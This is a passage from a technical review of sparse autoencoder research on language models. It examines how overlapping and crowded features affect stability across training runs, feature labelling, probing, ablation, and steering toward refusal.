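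Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts for which every run learns features. Another possibility is that density partly measures how far training has moved a feature from its random starting point. A feature that had barely moved would have a density close to the chance level, about 0.15 for a dictionary of this shape, and would match nothing in another run. The results at different stages of training fit this account. After 50 million tokens, only 15% of the features labelled stable or unstable were stable, and the six statistics separated the two groups even better, with an AUROC of 0.937. After a billion tokens, 76% were stable. Tracking individual features through training would show whether their density rises before they begin to match features in other runs.

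### Could the matches be accidental?

Density and stability are both calculated from decoder cosines, so crowding might predict matches for purely geometric reasons. Lim and colleagues tested this with the rotation check mentioned earlier, comparing each dictionary with a randomly rotated copy of the other run's dictionary. No pair reached a cosine of 0.7, so they labelled the features with the highest cosines as stable, keeping the same proportion as before. Density predicted these labels no better than chance (0.501).

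The rotation rules out dense packing by itself as the explanation, but because it moves the whole crowded region away, it can't rule out that the region reappears in every run with different features in it. To test this, the researchers compared the features' activations. The median correlation between a stable feature and its best match in another run was 0.90. It was at most 0.03 with the second-best match, the nearest neighbour in the feature's own dictionary, or a random feature of similar frequency. Correlation with the best match was highest in the most crowded tenth of features, at 0.95, and lowest in the most isolated tenth, at 0.87. When the researchers also required an activation correlation of at least 0.5 for a match, the six statistics predicted stability as well as before.

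These correlations are hard to explain by arbitrary tiling. Suppose that features on a curve fire one at a time and that a new run shifts all the boundaries by a random amount. Each feature would then share between half and all of its firings with its best match, and the rest with the next feature along the curve. For rare features that fire at a fairly constant strength, the correlation is close to the share of firings in common, so typical values would be 0.75 for the best match and 0.25 for the next. The measured values of 0.90 and at most 0.03 seem closer to what fixed boundaries would produce. However, a minority of features could behave differently without much effect on the median, and that minority may well include the features on some curves.

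The result also counts against sharding, to the extent that shards result from random initialization. It does not count against merging, because a merged "red" feature should be crowded and fire on the same tokens in every run, yet still not match any single direction in the network. Another reason for caution is that a lower k, which made dictionaries more stable in experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues and by Lim and colleagues, is also the setting that Peng and colleagues blame for splitting. Training may reliably produce a feature that the network does not use.

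All the runs in these studies also used their training data in the same order. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes features easier to match. If the order of the data determines how a concept is divided into features, even arbitrary divisions would reappear, and only runs with reshuffled data could show that they are arbitrary.

### Other models

A classifier trained on Pythia-70m worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models as classifiers trained on those models' own labels. Its AUROC was 0.848 against 0.852 on Pythia-160m, and 0.816 against 0.831 on Pythia-410m. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, because of a difference in scale. The rise in reconstruction error varied 142 times as much between features in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70m, so it outweighed the other statistics. Rescaling each statistic to GPT-2's own average and spread raised the score to 0.772,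 against 0.823 for a classifier trained on GPT-2.

Density was still the best single predictor in GPT-2, but its AUROC was only 0.698, so the link between crowding and stability is noticeably weaker outside the Pythia family. Lim and colleagues tested only TopK autoencoders, at one layer per model. It is unknown whether the link holds for L1 autoencoders, which had almost no unstable features in GPT-2, or for Gemma Scope's JumpReLU dictionaries. The Gemma Scope dictionaries cannot be used to test this because, according to Paulo and Belrose, they all started from the same random seed.

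### Low rank is not the same as crowding

Gerasimov and colleagues find that unstable features occupy fewer dimensions, while Lim and colleagues find them in the less crowded parts of the dictionary. The results are compatible because effective rank measures how a whole set of features spreads out, and neighbour density depends only on a feature's ten closest directions.

A rough calculation shows that the unstable features' lower effective rank barely brings them closer together. In the main GPT-2 setting, about 1,600 features were unstable, and their effective rank was about 498, compared with 621 for the stable set. For 1,600 random directions, the average cosine with the nearest neighbour would be about 0.15 in 498 dimensions and about 0.135 in 621.

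Conversely, a set can spread over nearly all the dimensions and still be very crowded locally. A hundred tight groups like the merged colours, each in a different part of the space, would have a high effective rank and a high density. Stable features may be arranged this way, but neither paper measures both quantities on the same dictionaries. Computing neighbour density for the 96 GPT-2 runs would test this directly.

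### The missing near-duplicates

Lim and colleagues report that near-duplicates make up about 0% of live features at every setting of k. Other studies count thousands of close pairs or more. At least part of the difference arises because the studies define closeness differently, although Lim and colleagues do not state the cosine threshold they used.

The results do not conflict at a very high threshold. The earlier count for Gemma Scope found between 10 and 100 features with a neighbour above 0.97 in some dictionaries, and 100 features are only 0.6% of a dictionary with 16,384 features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* finds far more because it uses a threshold of 0.7 and counts pairs instead of features. Its largest total also comes from dictionaries eight times as wide as those for Pythia-70m. If Lim and colleagues also used 0.7, the difference would be real, and width and training method would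 be the most likely causes.

Another problem with the 0.7 threshold is that researchers use it to decide whether features from different runs are the same. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* also uses it to call two features within a dictionary redundant, and anyone who accepts the first use should accept the second. Colour and merged red have a cosine of 0.71, so anyone who thinks they are different features should also doubt matches of that strength between runs.

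In the Pythia-70m dictionaries, the average cosine between a feature and its best match in another run was 0.79, an angle of about 38 degrees, so many matches are approximate. The high correlations between activations are better evidence that the features correspond. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the share of stable features fell for every sparsity rule, but L1 remained the most stable and TopK remained less stable than JumpReLU.

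### Comparing whole dictionaries by transport

A yes-or-no match also handles splitting badly. If one run has a single feature and another has two that divide its firings, one-to-one matching leaves a feature without a partner. Suvorikova and colleagues avoid this with optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Each feature gets a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total energy (mean squared activation). A plan P then moves all the weight in one dictionary to the other, where Pⱼₖ is the amount that goes from feature j to feature k. The discrepancy between the dictionaries is:

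D = Σ Pⱼₖ × 2(1 − ρ(j, k))

Here ρ is activation similarity, so the penalty for moving weight between two features is zero if they always fire in proportion and 2 per unit if they never fire together. One feature can send its weight to several others. An added term favours plans that spread the weight out, which makes the solution unique and easier to estimate.

In one example, two runs on TinyStories-1M, a tiny story-writing model, each had a feature for words such as "mom" and "dad". The plan sent 98.75% of the first feature's weight to the second, but this supplied only 54.76% of the second's weight. The second feature has about 1.8 times the first's share of energy, so the rest of its weight has to come from other features. A threshold would have recorded only a match or a failure, not how the weight was divided.

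In the same small model, the share of features that matched across pairs of runs depended heavily on the similarity measure. Only 1.1% of features had a match with a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more, while 29% to 31%, depending on the topic of the text, had one with an activation similarity of 0.7 or more. Features can thus activate similarly in two runs but have quite different decoder directions. However, these dictionaries had just 64 features with 16 active on each token, so the average feature fired on a quarter of all tokens. Activation similarity is high between such frequent features even when they are unrelated, and the gap would probably be smaller in a sparser dictionary.

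Runs also agreed less on stories about families, where the average discrepancy was 1.054, than on stories about animals, where it was 1.028. This held for all 190 pairs among 20 runs. The difference did not appear in GPT-2, Pythia-160M or a larger TinyStories model, where the confidence intervals for the difference, based on ten runs of each, included zero.

The results are more consistent for weak features, which account for a disproportionate share of the discrepancy between runs. In those three models, Suvorikova and colleagues sorted each dictionary's features by energy. The strongest features, together holding half of the energy, accounted for 16% to 29% of the discrepancy, while the weakest, with a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40%. This agrees with the finding from GPT-2 that unstable features fire rarely and contribute little, and with the predictive power of mean activation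 in Pythia-70m. However, the exact shares depend on how strongly the method favours spreading weight across features. In Pythia-160M, less than 30% of the weight stayed on the same feature even when the researchers compared a dictionary with itself.

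## What overlap does to the explanation of a single feature

A feature that reappears in every training run can still have a misleading explanation. The explanation is usually a short label, such as "words that start with S", which a person or a language model writes after reading text on which the feature fires. Labels work well when each concept has exactly one feature. When features overlap, a label can leave out exceptions that other features cover, and one feature may account for only part of its concept's influence. A label can also describe a narrow feature accurately when the broader concept has no feature.

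### Exceptions that a label leaves out

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, uses a common method to score feature labels. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a label describing it. The model then receives new passages, some that activate the feature and some chosen at random, and uses the label to predict which ones activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions.

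This procedure is poorly suited to finding exceptions. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on 95% of words starting with S but, because of absorption, not on the other 5%. The passages used to write the label show only where the feature fires, so they don't reveal the missing words. In the test, an exception affects the score only if a random passage contains a missing word and no other word that starts with S. If one random passage in fifty is like this, and random passages make up half the test, the exceptions lower the label's score by one percentage point.

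Labels that are too broad go undetected for a similar reason. Suppose a language model labels the merged red feature "colour words". The label is right about every passage that activates the feature, and wrong only about random passages that mention some other colour. Passages that activate the feature's neighbours would be a much harder test, because the label would be wrong about every passage that activates only merged blue.

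### Ranking passages by activation

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* uses a stricter test, in which an explanation must predict how strongly a feature fires as well as whether it fires. A small language model, Mistral 7B, reads the 20 passages with the strongest activations and writes a one-sentence explanation. In each of 20 questions, it then ranks three other passages, with high, middle and low activation, using only the explanation. An answer is correct only if the whole order is right, so guessing would score about 17%.

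To compare the ranking test with others, the researchers invented 80 features, each with a correct explanation and one that swapped high and middle activations. The ranking test scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features, while tests that measure only whether a feature fires did so for at most 22. But the two explanations differed only in activation strength, so the comparison was bound to favour a test that measures strength.

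The researchers then applied the ranking test to 80 features from each autoencoder, 20 from each quarter by dominance (a feature's average share of the total activation). The most dominant quarter scored 61.8% on average and the other three 64.1%. The gap is small, less than half a question out of 20. The most dominant quarter scored lower in 65.2% of autoencoders.

It also varied by design. Among the designs in the table, Matryoshka autoencoders nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, P-annealing changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training, and Gated autoencoders compute separately whether a feature fires and how strongly.

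| Design | Most dominant quarter | Least dominant quarter | Most dominant quarter minus the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 69.9% | −5.9 points |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.6% | −5.1 points |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 66.5% | −4.0 points |
| P-annealing | 67.1% | 72.3% | −3.2 points |
| L1 | 60.5% | 62.1% | −1.1 points |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 58.0% | +1.1 points |
| Gated | 60.8% | 60.6% | +1.7 points |

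The differences for JumpReLU and Gated were not statistically significant. The paper suggests that these two designs are exceptions only because their default settings left too many features active. On synthetic data with controlled sparsity, the most dominant features matched known concepts less distinctly in all 15 JumpReLU autoencoders but in only 3 of the 15 Gated ones, so this explanation is more convincing for JumpReLU.

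Firing frequency does not explain the gap, which stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 points when the researchers compared features that fire about equally often. The size of the gap depends heavily on which language models write and judge the explanations. On six autoencoders, the average gap ranged from 3.3 to 18.8 points across different combinations of the two. The direction was also less consistent in larger networks. Among autoencoders for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, only 42% to 50% had lower scores for the dominant features, about the share expected if there were no gap. For Gemma 2 9B, the share was 75%.

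### Does redundancy lower the scores?

Dominant features also have more close neighbours, but the two findings don't establish that redundancy makes these features harder to explain. Training might assign several features to a common concept because representing it finely reduces the loss most, and those features would also supply much of the activation. What the features respond to may also affect how easy they are to explain. Many of the dominant features with low scores responded to XML markup, while those with high scores responded to general patterns such as commas in lists.

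The synthetic data are evidence that the gap can arise without redundancy. Almost no features there had close neighbours, yet in 71 of 105 autoencoders the most dominant quarter of features matched single concepts significantly less distinctly than the rest. Many of these features seemed to respond to either of two concepts. Their average correlation with the best "one or the other" combination of two concepts was 0.616, compared with 0.363 for less dominant features. They also correlated more strongly with their best single concept (0.447 against 0.273), so they were not simply worse at following concepts. A direct test for language models would compare equally dominant features with and without close neighbours.

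Close features tend to have similar explanations, though with many exceptions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports a rank correlation of 0.42 between decoder cosine and explanation similarity (the cosine between the explanations' embeddings) across 95,206 pairs. The correlation was positive in 130 of 136 autoencoders.

Two features with similar labels may not be duplicates, because a short explanation can leave out the difference between them. For example, "determiners" would describe both a feature that fires on "the" and one that fires on possessives. Different labels are also weak evidence that two features contribute different content, since labels describe when features fire rather than what they contribute.

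### Precise labels for parts of a concept

Scoring features one at a time can also hide the lack of a feature for a general concept. Suppose a narrow dictionary has one feature for colour, whose label predicts its firings with 90% accuracy, and a wide dictionary has ten features for merged colours, whose labels each reach 95%. The wide dictionary has the higher average, even though none of its features represents colour in general. The score doesn't penalise this because it covers only the features that exist. To find out whether a concept has its own feature, a researcher has to start with the concept and look for a matching feature.

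In sparse probing, the researcher collects examples with and without a concept, picks the k features whose average activation differs most between the two groups, and trains a linear classifier on those k activations. Karvonen and colleagues use k = 1, 2 and 5, and focus on k = 1 because a concept is easiest to interpret when it matches a single feature.

The table gives the accuracy of such a probe in four invented cases. In each case, half the examples contain the concept, and no feature fires on the other half.

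| How the dictionary represents the concept | 1 feature | 2 features | 5 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature without exceptions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two features that always fire together | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One feature covering 95% of cases, with ten others sharing the rest equally | 97.5% | 97.8% | 98.5% |
| Ten features covering a tenth of the cases each | 55% | 60% | 75% |

When a concept is split evenly among features, a probe has very low accuracy with one feature and improves steadily as it gains more. Absorption hardly affects the one-feature accuracy, and duplicates do not affect it at all. High accuracy with one feature therefore shows that the concept has a main feature, but not that this feature is complete or unique.

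### How many features a probe needs in practice

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 yes-or-no questions about text, using autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The probes worked better when they used more features and when the autoencoders were less sparse, while dictionary width made little difference. The researchers settled on 16 features for probes that are easy to interpret and 128 for better performance.

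Even these probes did worse on average than logistic regression on the network's full activation. To see whether they were still useful for some questions, the researchers used validation data to choose the best method for each question, with and without autoencoder probes as an option. Autoencoder probes were best on 14 of the 113 questions, but including them slightly lowered the average score on the test data. They also brought no overall benefit when training examples were scarce, imbalanced or partly mislabelled.

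So one feature, or even 16, usually misses some of what the activation contains about a question. But the missing information may not be in siblings of the best feature. One question is whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page, and there is little reason to expect a single feature for that. Probes can also pick up features that happen to accompany the concept in the training examples.

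One probe used eight features to detect whether a sentence mentions a living room. A language model ranked the features by how relevant their labels were, placing one for living rooms first and one for objects in scientific experiments last. The living-room feature alone had an AUROC 0.024 higher than all eight together on sentences whose language the researchers had altered. Before concluding that a concept has split, a researcher should therefore check whether the additional features cover cases that the best feature misses, and whether they do so on new kinds of text.

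The more recent *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* compares several measures across 246 autoencoders from *SAEBench*. A combined ranking for reconstruction and interpretability correlated at only 0.26 with the results of probing with five features. An autoencoder can thus reconstruct activations accurately and have features that are easy to label without representing a given concept in a few features.

### Importance divided among related features

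Splitting also affects attribution. If g is the gradient of the output score with respect to the activation, feature i contributes approximately:

contribution(i) = fᵢ(g·dᵢ)

Suppose six related features each contribute 4% of the total on some token, and an unrelated feature contributes 10%. A researcher who keeps only contributions above 5% would keep the unrelated feature and lose the concept that the other six share, even though those six together contribute 24%.

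Researchers who trace circuits, the chains of features that lead to an output, deal with this by grouping features. In work published in 2025, Anthropic used features from transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a layer's output from its input. For a given prompt, the method produces a graph of the active features and their effects on one another. The graph is hard to read even without its weakest parts, so researchers combine features that seem to play the same role into a supernode. For example, when a prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they put several features related to Texas into one supernode.

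A supernode restores the importance that individual features lose, as long as the differences between its members do not matter for the prompt. Sometimes they do matter. For example, the base64 features for letters and digits seem to belong together, but they have different effects on whether the model predicts a digit next. Researchers can test a supernode by changing all its members at once and checking whether the output changes as expected, though this does not show that every member was needed.

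Grouping also relies on the labels, which may be misleading for the reasons above. In the absorption example from Gemma 2 2B, the feature for "short" also encodes that the word starts with S. Someone who reads only its label would leave it out of a supernode for words that start with S, and the graph would then seem to show that the network had not used the first letter.

A supernode for one prompt cannot include features that fire only on other prompts. If ten features cover colour in ten separate contexts, each prompt activates only one of them, so there is nothing to group. A researcher can see their shared role only by comparing many prompts and using the same groups throughout.

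### What a feature reads and what it writes

A label based on firings describes a feature's input. Liu and Deng show that its output can look quite different. They score every token t in the model's vocabulary in two ways, where eᵢ is the feature's row in the encoder matrix:

input score = eᵢ·(embedding of t)

output score = dᵢ·(output direction of t), after normalizing dᵢ as the model does before its final step

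A token's embedding is the vector the network starts with when it reads that token, and its output direction is the direction that raises the token's score as the next word. A side of the feature counts as coherent if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and the scores are concentrated on a few tokens.

By this standard, on average only about a quarter of features in the Gemma 2 models had a coherent output side. The exact share depends on thresholds the researchers chose after inspecting examples. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, where coherent output sides are rare, a feature may have a clear label but an output list that looks like noise. Such a feature may still have an effect, because many later layers transform its contribution before it reaches the output.

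Liu and Deng tested whether the output lists are meaningful by removing features with a coherent output side and measuring the change in the score of the list's top token. They paired each feature with one that fired at the same position but lacked a coherent output side. Removing the coherent feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model.

Other features mainly affect attention, which moves information between tokens. Some change which earlier tokens a token attends to, and others make later tokens more likely to attend to it. Removing features of the first kind changed the relevant attention pattern by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing comparison features, and for the second kind the range was 9 to 37 times. Describing the text on which such a feature fires would not reveal its effect on attention.

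The distinction between a feature's inputs and outputs is particularly useful for crowded features. Two features with the same decoder direction have the same output list and affect the next attention layer in the same way for a given activation, however different their labels are. Looking only at inputs would therefore exaggerate the difference between shards. But shards do fire in separate contexts, which would be missed by looking only at outputs.

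Autoencoders with better labels are also not much better for steering a network's output. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders and compared their average label scores with how well their features steered the network. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.298, so the autoencoder with the better labels steered better in about 65% of pairs. They compared whole autoencoders, so the correlation could differ for individual features.

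### Reading a feature alongside others

These problems suggest a procedure for explaining a feature in a crowded dictionary. Feature 6510 from the absorption example, the feature for words that start with S, illustrates it.

1. Write a provisional label from passages across the whole range of activation. Earlier work that *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reviews found that labels written from the strongest examples alone tend to be too narrow.
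2. List the ten nearest working features by decoder cosine and read the passages on which they fire. Revise the label until it separates the feature from these neighbours, and test it on their passages as well as on random text. If no label separates them, explain them as a group.
3. Find the features that most often fire on the same tokens, including those with dissimilar decoder directions, and compute containment both ways. If nearly all of the feature's firings fall within those of another, the label may describe only a special case of a broader concept.
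4. Collect text that the label covers but on which the feature is silent, such as "short" for feature 6510. If a linear probe for the concept is available, with direction p, rank the other active features by fⱼ(dⱼ·p), their contribution along that direction. This would find feature 1085, which is probably not on the list of neighbours.
5. Look at the tokens that the decoder direction promotes, and measure what changes when the feature is removed from text on which it fires. Compare the results with those for its neighbours, since features with different labels but the same effects may be shards.
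6. Record the exceptions with the label, as in "words that start with S, except variants of 'short', which feature 1085 covers". When estimating how much the concept matters, add up the contributions of all the features that carry it.

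## What overlap does to steering and ablation

The way contributions from several features add up also matters for removing a concept from the network. Ablation subtracts only what one feature writes, so anything its neighbours write along the same direction stays in the activation. Crowding also predicts, to some extent, how strongly a feature needs to be steered, though the reason is less obvious because the steering vector doesn't depend on any other feature.

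### What a single ablation leaves behind

Suppose two features have decoder directions with cosine 0.7, and on some token the first fires at 3 and the second at 2. The first contributes 3 units along its own direction and the second contributes 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 along that same direction, for a total of 4.4. Ablating the first feature removes 3 units and leaves 1.4, almost a third of the total.

A researcher could instead remove the activation's entire component along the first direction. This leaves nothing along that direction, but it also shrinks the second feature's contribution from a length of 2 to 2√(1 − 0.7²), or about 1.43. Setting the first feature to −1.4 instead of 0 has the same result. The table compares the options, assuming that no other feature contributes.

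| Intervention | Left along the first direction | Length of the second feature's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 2 |
| Ablate the first feature | 1.4 | 2 |
| Remove the whole component along the first direction | 0 | 1.43 |
| Ablate both features | 0 | 0 |

The right intervention depends on whether the two features represent the same concept. If they do, ablating only the first is incomplete. If the second represents something else, the other two interventions damage it. The cosine is 0.7 in either case, so it can't be used to tell which case applies.

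With absorption, ablation can also miss whole tokens or remove more than intended. In an example from *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), the India feature has absorbed the content of the Asia feature. Ablating the Asia feature therefore has no effect on the token "India", while ablating the India feature also removes the Asia content.

A feature's decoder direction only partly predicts what ablating the feature will do. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found a correlation of 0.657 between the cosine of a feature's direction with a target direction and the specificity of the feature's ablation effect. That leaves more than half of the variance in specificity unexplained, and some features had a specificity of zero or less.

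### Removing groups of features

If several features share a concept, a researcher can ablate them together. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, did this in Gemma 2 2B with three dictionaries of about 65,000 features each, on four tasks in which the prompt determines the answer. In one, the copying task, the prompt contains a sequence of random words and later repeats it, and the model has to give the word that followed the first time.

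For each task, they selected features that were active on at least 90% of the examples and consistently active across different kinds of prompt. They set all of these to zero at the last token of the prompt and added back the autoencoder's reconstruction error so that nothing else changed. The table shows how often the model still answered correctly on examples it had previously got right, with the number of ablated features in brackets.

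| Task | L1 | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the next word | 95.7% (5) | 65.1% (5) | 64.3% (4) |
| Finding the label for a set of words | 76.5% (25) | 18.4% (9) | 19.9% (14) |
| Applying a made-up rule | 71.3% (78) | 47.1% (22) | 17.9% (20) |
| Translating a word | 89.9% (27) | 72.9% (14) | 66.0% (16) |

Ablating control sets matched for size, firing frequency and strength left accuracy between 92% and 99%. The selected features therefore matter to the tasks, but removing them often left much of the ability intact. For the made-up rules, ablating 78 features in the L1 dictionary did far less damage than ablating 20 in the Matryoshka dictionary.

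One possible reason is that the selection rule may miss relevant features. If several features perform the same operation in different contexts, each fires on only some of the examples, fails the 90% test and is not ablated. The network might also carry the information through other tokens, since the ablation affects only one position. The experiment does not distinguish these explanations, and Hoang and colleagues did not report how close the selected directions were to one another.

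Facts can involve far more features. The researchers used a method that searches for the smallest set of features needed to change a city's country, for instance from France to Japan, without changing its language or continent. It selected 12,900 features in the L1 dictionary, about a fifth of the total, and 2,828 in the TopK one. Many of the selected features were active in only a few contexts, so some may hardly matter. Even so, a researcher can't expect to find a single "country" feature to switch off.

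*ESSI* (2026) removes concepts from an image generator and checks for incomplete removal. The researchers train a linear probe on the network's raw activations, so it can detect the concept even if features outside the chosen set carry it. They then scale the chosen features down, past zero if necessary, until the probe detects the concept in no more than 5% of the examples or the scale reaches −50. Like setting the first feature to −1.4 in the example above, scaling below zero cancels what other features contribute and can damage other concepts. Later layers and the text prompt can restore the concept even if it passes this check at one layer, so the researchers also examine the generated images.

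Finding the other features that carry a concept is a separate problem. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) addresses it for autoencoders from different training runs, where one feature in one autoencoder may correspond to several in another. It finds the best single match and also builds a replacement from up to eight features, adding at each step the one that brings their summed contribution closest to the original feature's. A similar search within one dictionary could show which other features would duplicate an ablated feature's contribution.

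Testing features one at a time can also make a shared direction look unimportant. Delisle and Tan ablated the 50 most important features in a GPT-2 dictionary separately and added up the increases in prediction loss. Removing only each feature's component along the network's dominant direction produced about 1% of that total. When they ablated a cluster of 455 features jointly, the same component accounted for 35% of the effect. The two groups contain different features, so the comparison is not a clean test, but we would expect this result if many features each contribute a little to one direction.

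The effects of separate ablations also do not sum to the effect of a joint ablation, so measuring what a group does requires ablating the whole group. For the 455 features, removing the parts along the dominant direction raised the loss by 0.825, and removing the rest raised it by 1.318. Removing both raised it by 2.385, more than the sum of 2.143.

### The same ablation can have different effects

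Ablating a feature subtracts fᵢdᵢ, so it always moves the activation along the same line, but its effect on the output can vary. Hoang and colleagues recorded how each ablation changed the scores of all possible next words in up to 64 contexts, then tested whether these changes pointed in the same direction.

A feature's effects rarely shared a single direction across contexts. Among the features selected for the city and country task that had enough usable contexts, they did so for 5 of 7,715 in the L1 dictionary, 14 of 1,167 in the TopK dictionary and 6 of 1,750 in the Matryoshka dictionary. For another 14% to 36%, the effects varied within a few dimensions. Across the copying, labelling, rule and translation tasks, only 3 of the 239 selected features had a single direction. Hoang and colleagues point out that a feature involved in copying has to make different words more likely when the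 word to copy changes.

This variation comes from the later layers of the network, so a feature without close neighbours would show it too. Overlap causes incomplete removal, but inconsistent effects are not necessarily due to it.

### Defining the cost of steering

Steering, unlike ablation, requires choosing a strength. A push that is too weak has no visible effect, and one that is too strong makes the model produce nonsense. In a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Khan and colleagues asked whether crowding could predict the strength a feature needs. They studied only the amplification of refusal, meaning pushes that make the model refuse more often.

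They add α times a feature's decoder direction to the activation and let B(α, f) be the share of prompts the model then refuses. The steering cost is the smallest α that raises this share by at least 10 percentage points:

α*(f) = min{α : B(α, f) − B(0) ≥ 0.10}

They measured it in three steps:

1. Select features as described earlier, by how much more often they fire on prompts from SALADBench, a safety benchmark, than on neutral text. The filter for effect on the output discards any feature that, at a reference strength, changes the probabilities of the next word by less than 0.01 in total. This left between 75 and 300 features, depending on the model and dictionary.
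2. Steer each remaining feature on 100 SALADBench prompts with coefficients of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. Leave out incoherent answers, which were about 24% of the total at layer 20, and identify refusals by stock phrases such as "I cannot".
3. Record the smallest coefficient that reaches the threshold. If none does, record only that the cost exceeds the range tested.

In the main condition for Gemma 2 2B, 88 of 100 features reached the threshold, and 87 of those had a cost of 2, 3 or 5, so the measure sorts features into only about three groups.

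The refusal count is also imperfect. Compared with an independent judge on 160 answers, the phrase list was nearly always right when it detected a refusal but missed 42.5% of refusals, mostly ones that avoided the stock phrases. Khan and colleagues argue that the true relationship with crowding is therefore stronger than the measured one. This holds if the errors are unrelated to the feature, but if some features tend to produce politely worded refusals, the list would overstate the loss of refusals for those features.

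The units are unclear too. The formula adds α times a unit vector, but the paper says the same coefficient applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24 of the 2B model as at layer 22, because activations are longer there. This makes sense only if the coefficient is multiplied by the activation's length. The ambiguity rules out comparing the side effects of steering across layers or models, but it does not affect the ranking of features within a layer if they were all scaled the same way.

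### Crowded features usually cost less

The researchers compared how strong a push each feature needed with its neighbour density, averaged over 50 neighbours, and with its maximum cosine. A negative rank correlation means that more crowded features tended to need a weaker push. The comparison includes two dictionary widths for the 2B model at layer 20, and the other Gemma dictionaries have 16,384 features.

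| Model and layer | Features that reached the threshold | Density, those features only | Density, all features | Maximum cosine, those features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, 16,384 features | 88 of 100 | −0.288 | −0.206 | −0.299 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, 65,536 features | 89 of 100 | −0.435 | −0.394 | −0.404 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 73 of 100 | −0.512 | −0.222 | −0.425 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 73 of 75 | −0.546 | −0.523 | −0.490 |
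| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 54 of 100 | −0.327 | −0.258 | −0.409 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 300 of 300 | −0.188 | −0.188 | −0.266 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 300 of 300 | −0.220 | −0.220 | −0.163 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 18 | 98 of 113 | 0.01 | +0.275 | 0.01 |

The link is clear in most of the Gemma conditions and weak in Llama. At layer 24 of the 2B model, which the table omits, steering mostly produced incoherent text and the correlations were not significant. Thresholds of 5, 15 and 20 points gave results similar to those at 10.

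The strongest correlations leave out the features that never reached the threshold. If isolation makes the threshold harder to reach, these features should be among the most isolated, and including them should strengthen the correlation or at least preserve it. At layer 22 of the 2B model, including them weakened it from −0.512 to −0.222, so the 27 excluded features must have been more crowded than the trend among the others would suggest. The 9B result at layer 20 does not have this problem, because only two features failed to reach the threshold.

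Khan and colleagues also conclude that the link is stronger in the larger model and fades towards the output. Layer 20 is 77% of the way through the 2B model but 48% of the way through the 9B model, so their main comparison differs in both model size and relative depth. Within the 2B model, the correlation was stronger at layer 22 than at layer 20 and disappeared at layer 24.

Density is more useful for sorting features than for choosing a coefficient. Together with the other two measures, it separated features with a cost of 3 or less from the rest with an AUROC of 0.822 in the best condition and 0.610 in the worst. But a regression that used all three to predict the logarithm of the cost explained at most 7% of the variance on held-out features, and only 2.5% in the 9B model at layer 20. The researchers attribute this to the coarse grid, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the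 rank correlations rely on the same grid. A few features with very high costs may also have contributed, because extreme values affect a regression more than a ranking.

Even so, density compared well with a simple alternative, the change in refusal rate at a coefficient of 1. In the wider 2B dictionary, that change had a correlation of only −0.339 with cost, although measuring it requires running the model with each feature steered.

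### Why co-activation predicted so little

Co-activation, measured on only 99 prompts, had no significant relationship with cost in the Gemma and Qwen conditions, except at layer 20 of the 9B model, where it seemed to predict higher cost (+0.328).

That exception came from missing data. Of the 75 features, 59 never fired on the 99 prompts, so their co-activation was automatically zero. The 16 that did fire showed no significant relationship. In Llama, more co-active features were slightly easier to steer, with correlations of −0.124 and −0.134. These correlations were weaker than those for density and came from a single run at each layer.

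The test therefore provides little evidence about co-activation itself. The selection of features is also in question. According to the paper, the 99 prompts came from the same pool as the ones used to select the features, yet most of the selected features appear never to fire on them. Such features cannot fire more often on these prompts than on neutral text. Selection and testing may have used different tokens or prompts, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Without an explanation, it is uncertain how many of the features have anything to do with safety or refusal.

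### Neighbours cannot amplify a push

Khan and colleagues suggest that steering a crowded feature also moves activations along its neighbours' directions. If another direction has cosine c with the steered one, adding α units along the steered direction adds αc along the other. The researchers argue that the neighbours amplify the effect when they also promote refusal.

The network receives only the activation plus αdᵢ, and this sum is the same whether dᵢ has fifty close neighbours or none. Adding fifty copies of dᵢ to the dictionary would raise its density to 1 but would not change the effect of steering. An analyst who ran the encoder on the steered activation might well find that the neighbours' activations had risen, but that rise would reflect the same added vector and not a further change to the activation.

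Density must therefore indicate something about the part of the space in which a feature lies. The simplest possibility is the topic. Suppose that refusals increase once the activation has moved a distance h along some refusal direction r. Steering along dᵢ moves it α(dᵢ·r), so:

α*(f) = h / (dᵢ·r)

A feature with cosine 0.3 to r would then need a third of the steering strength of one with cosine 0.1, regardless of their neighbours. If the dictionary has many features for refusal and related subjects, those features will have many close neighbours and also need less steering, so neighbour density will predict the required strength without affecting it.

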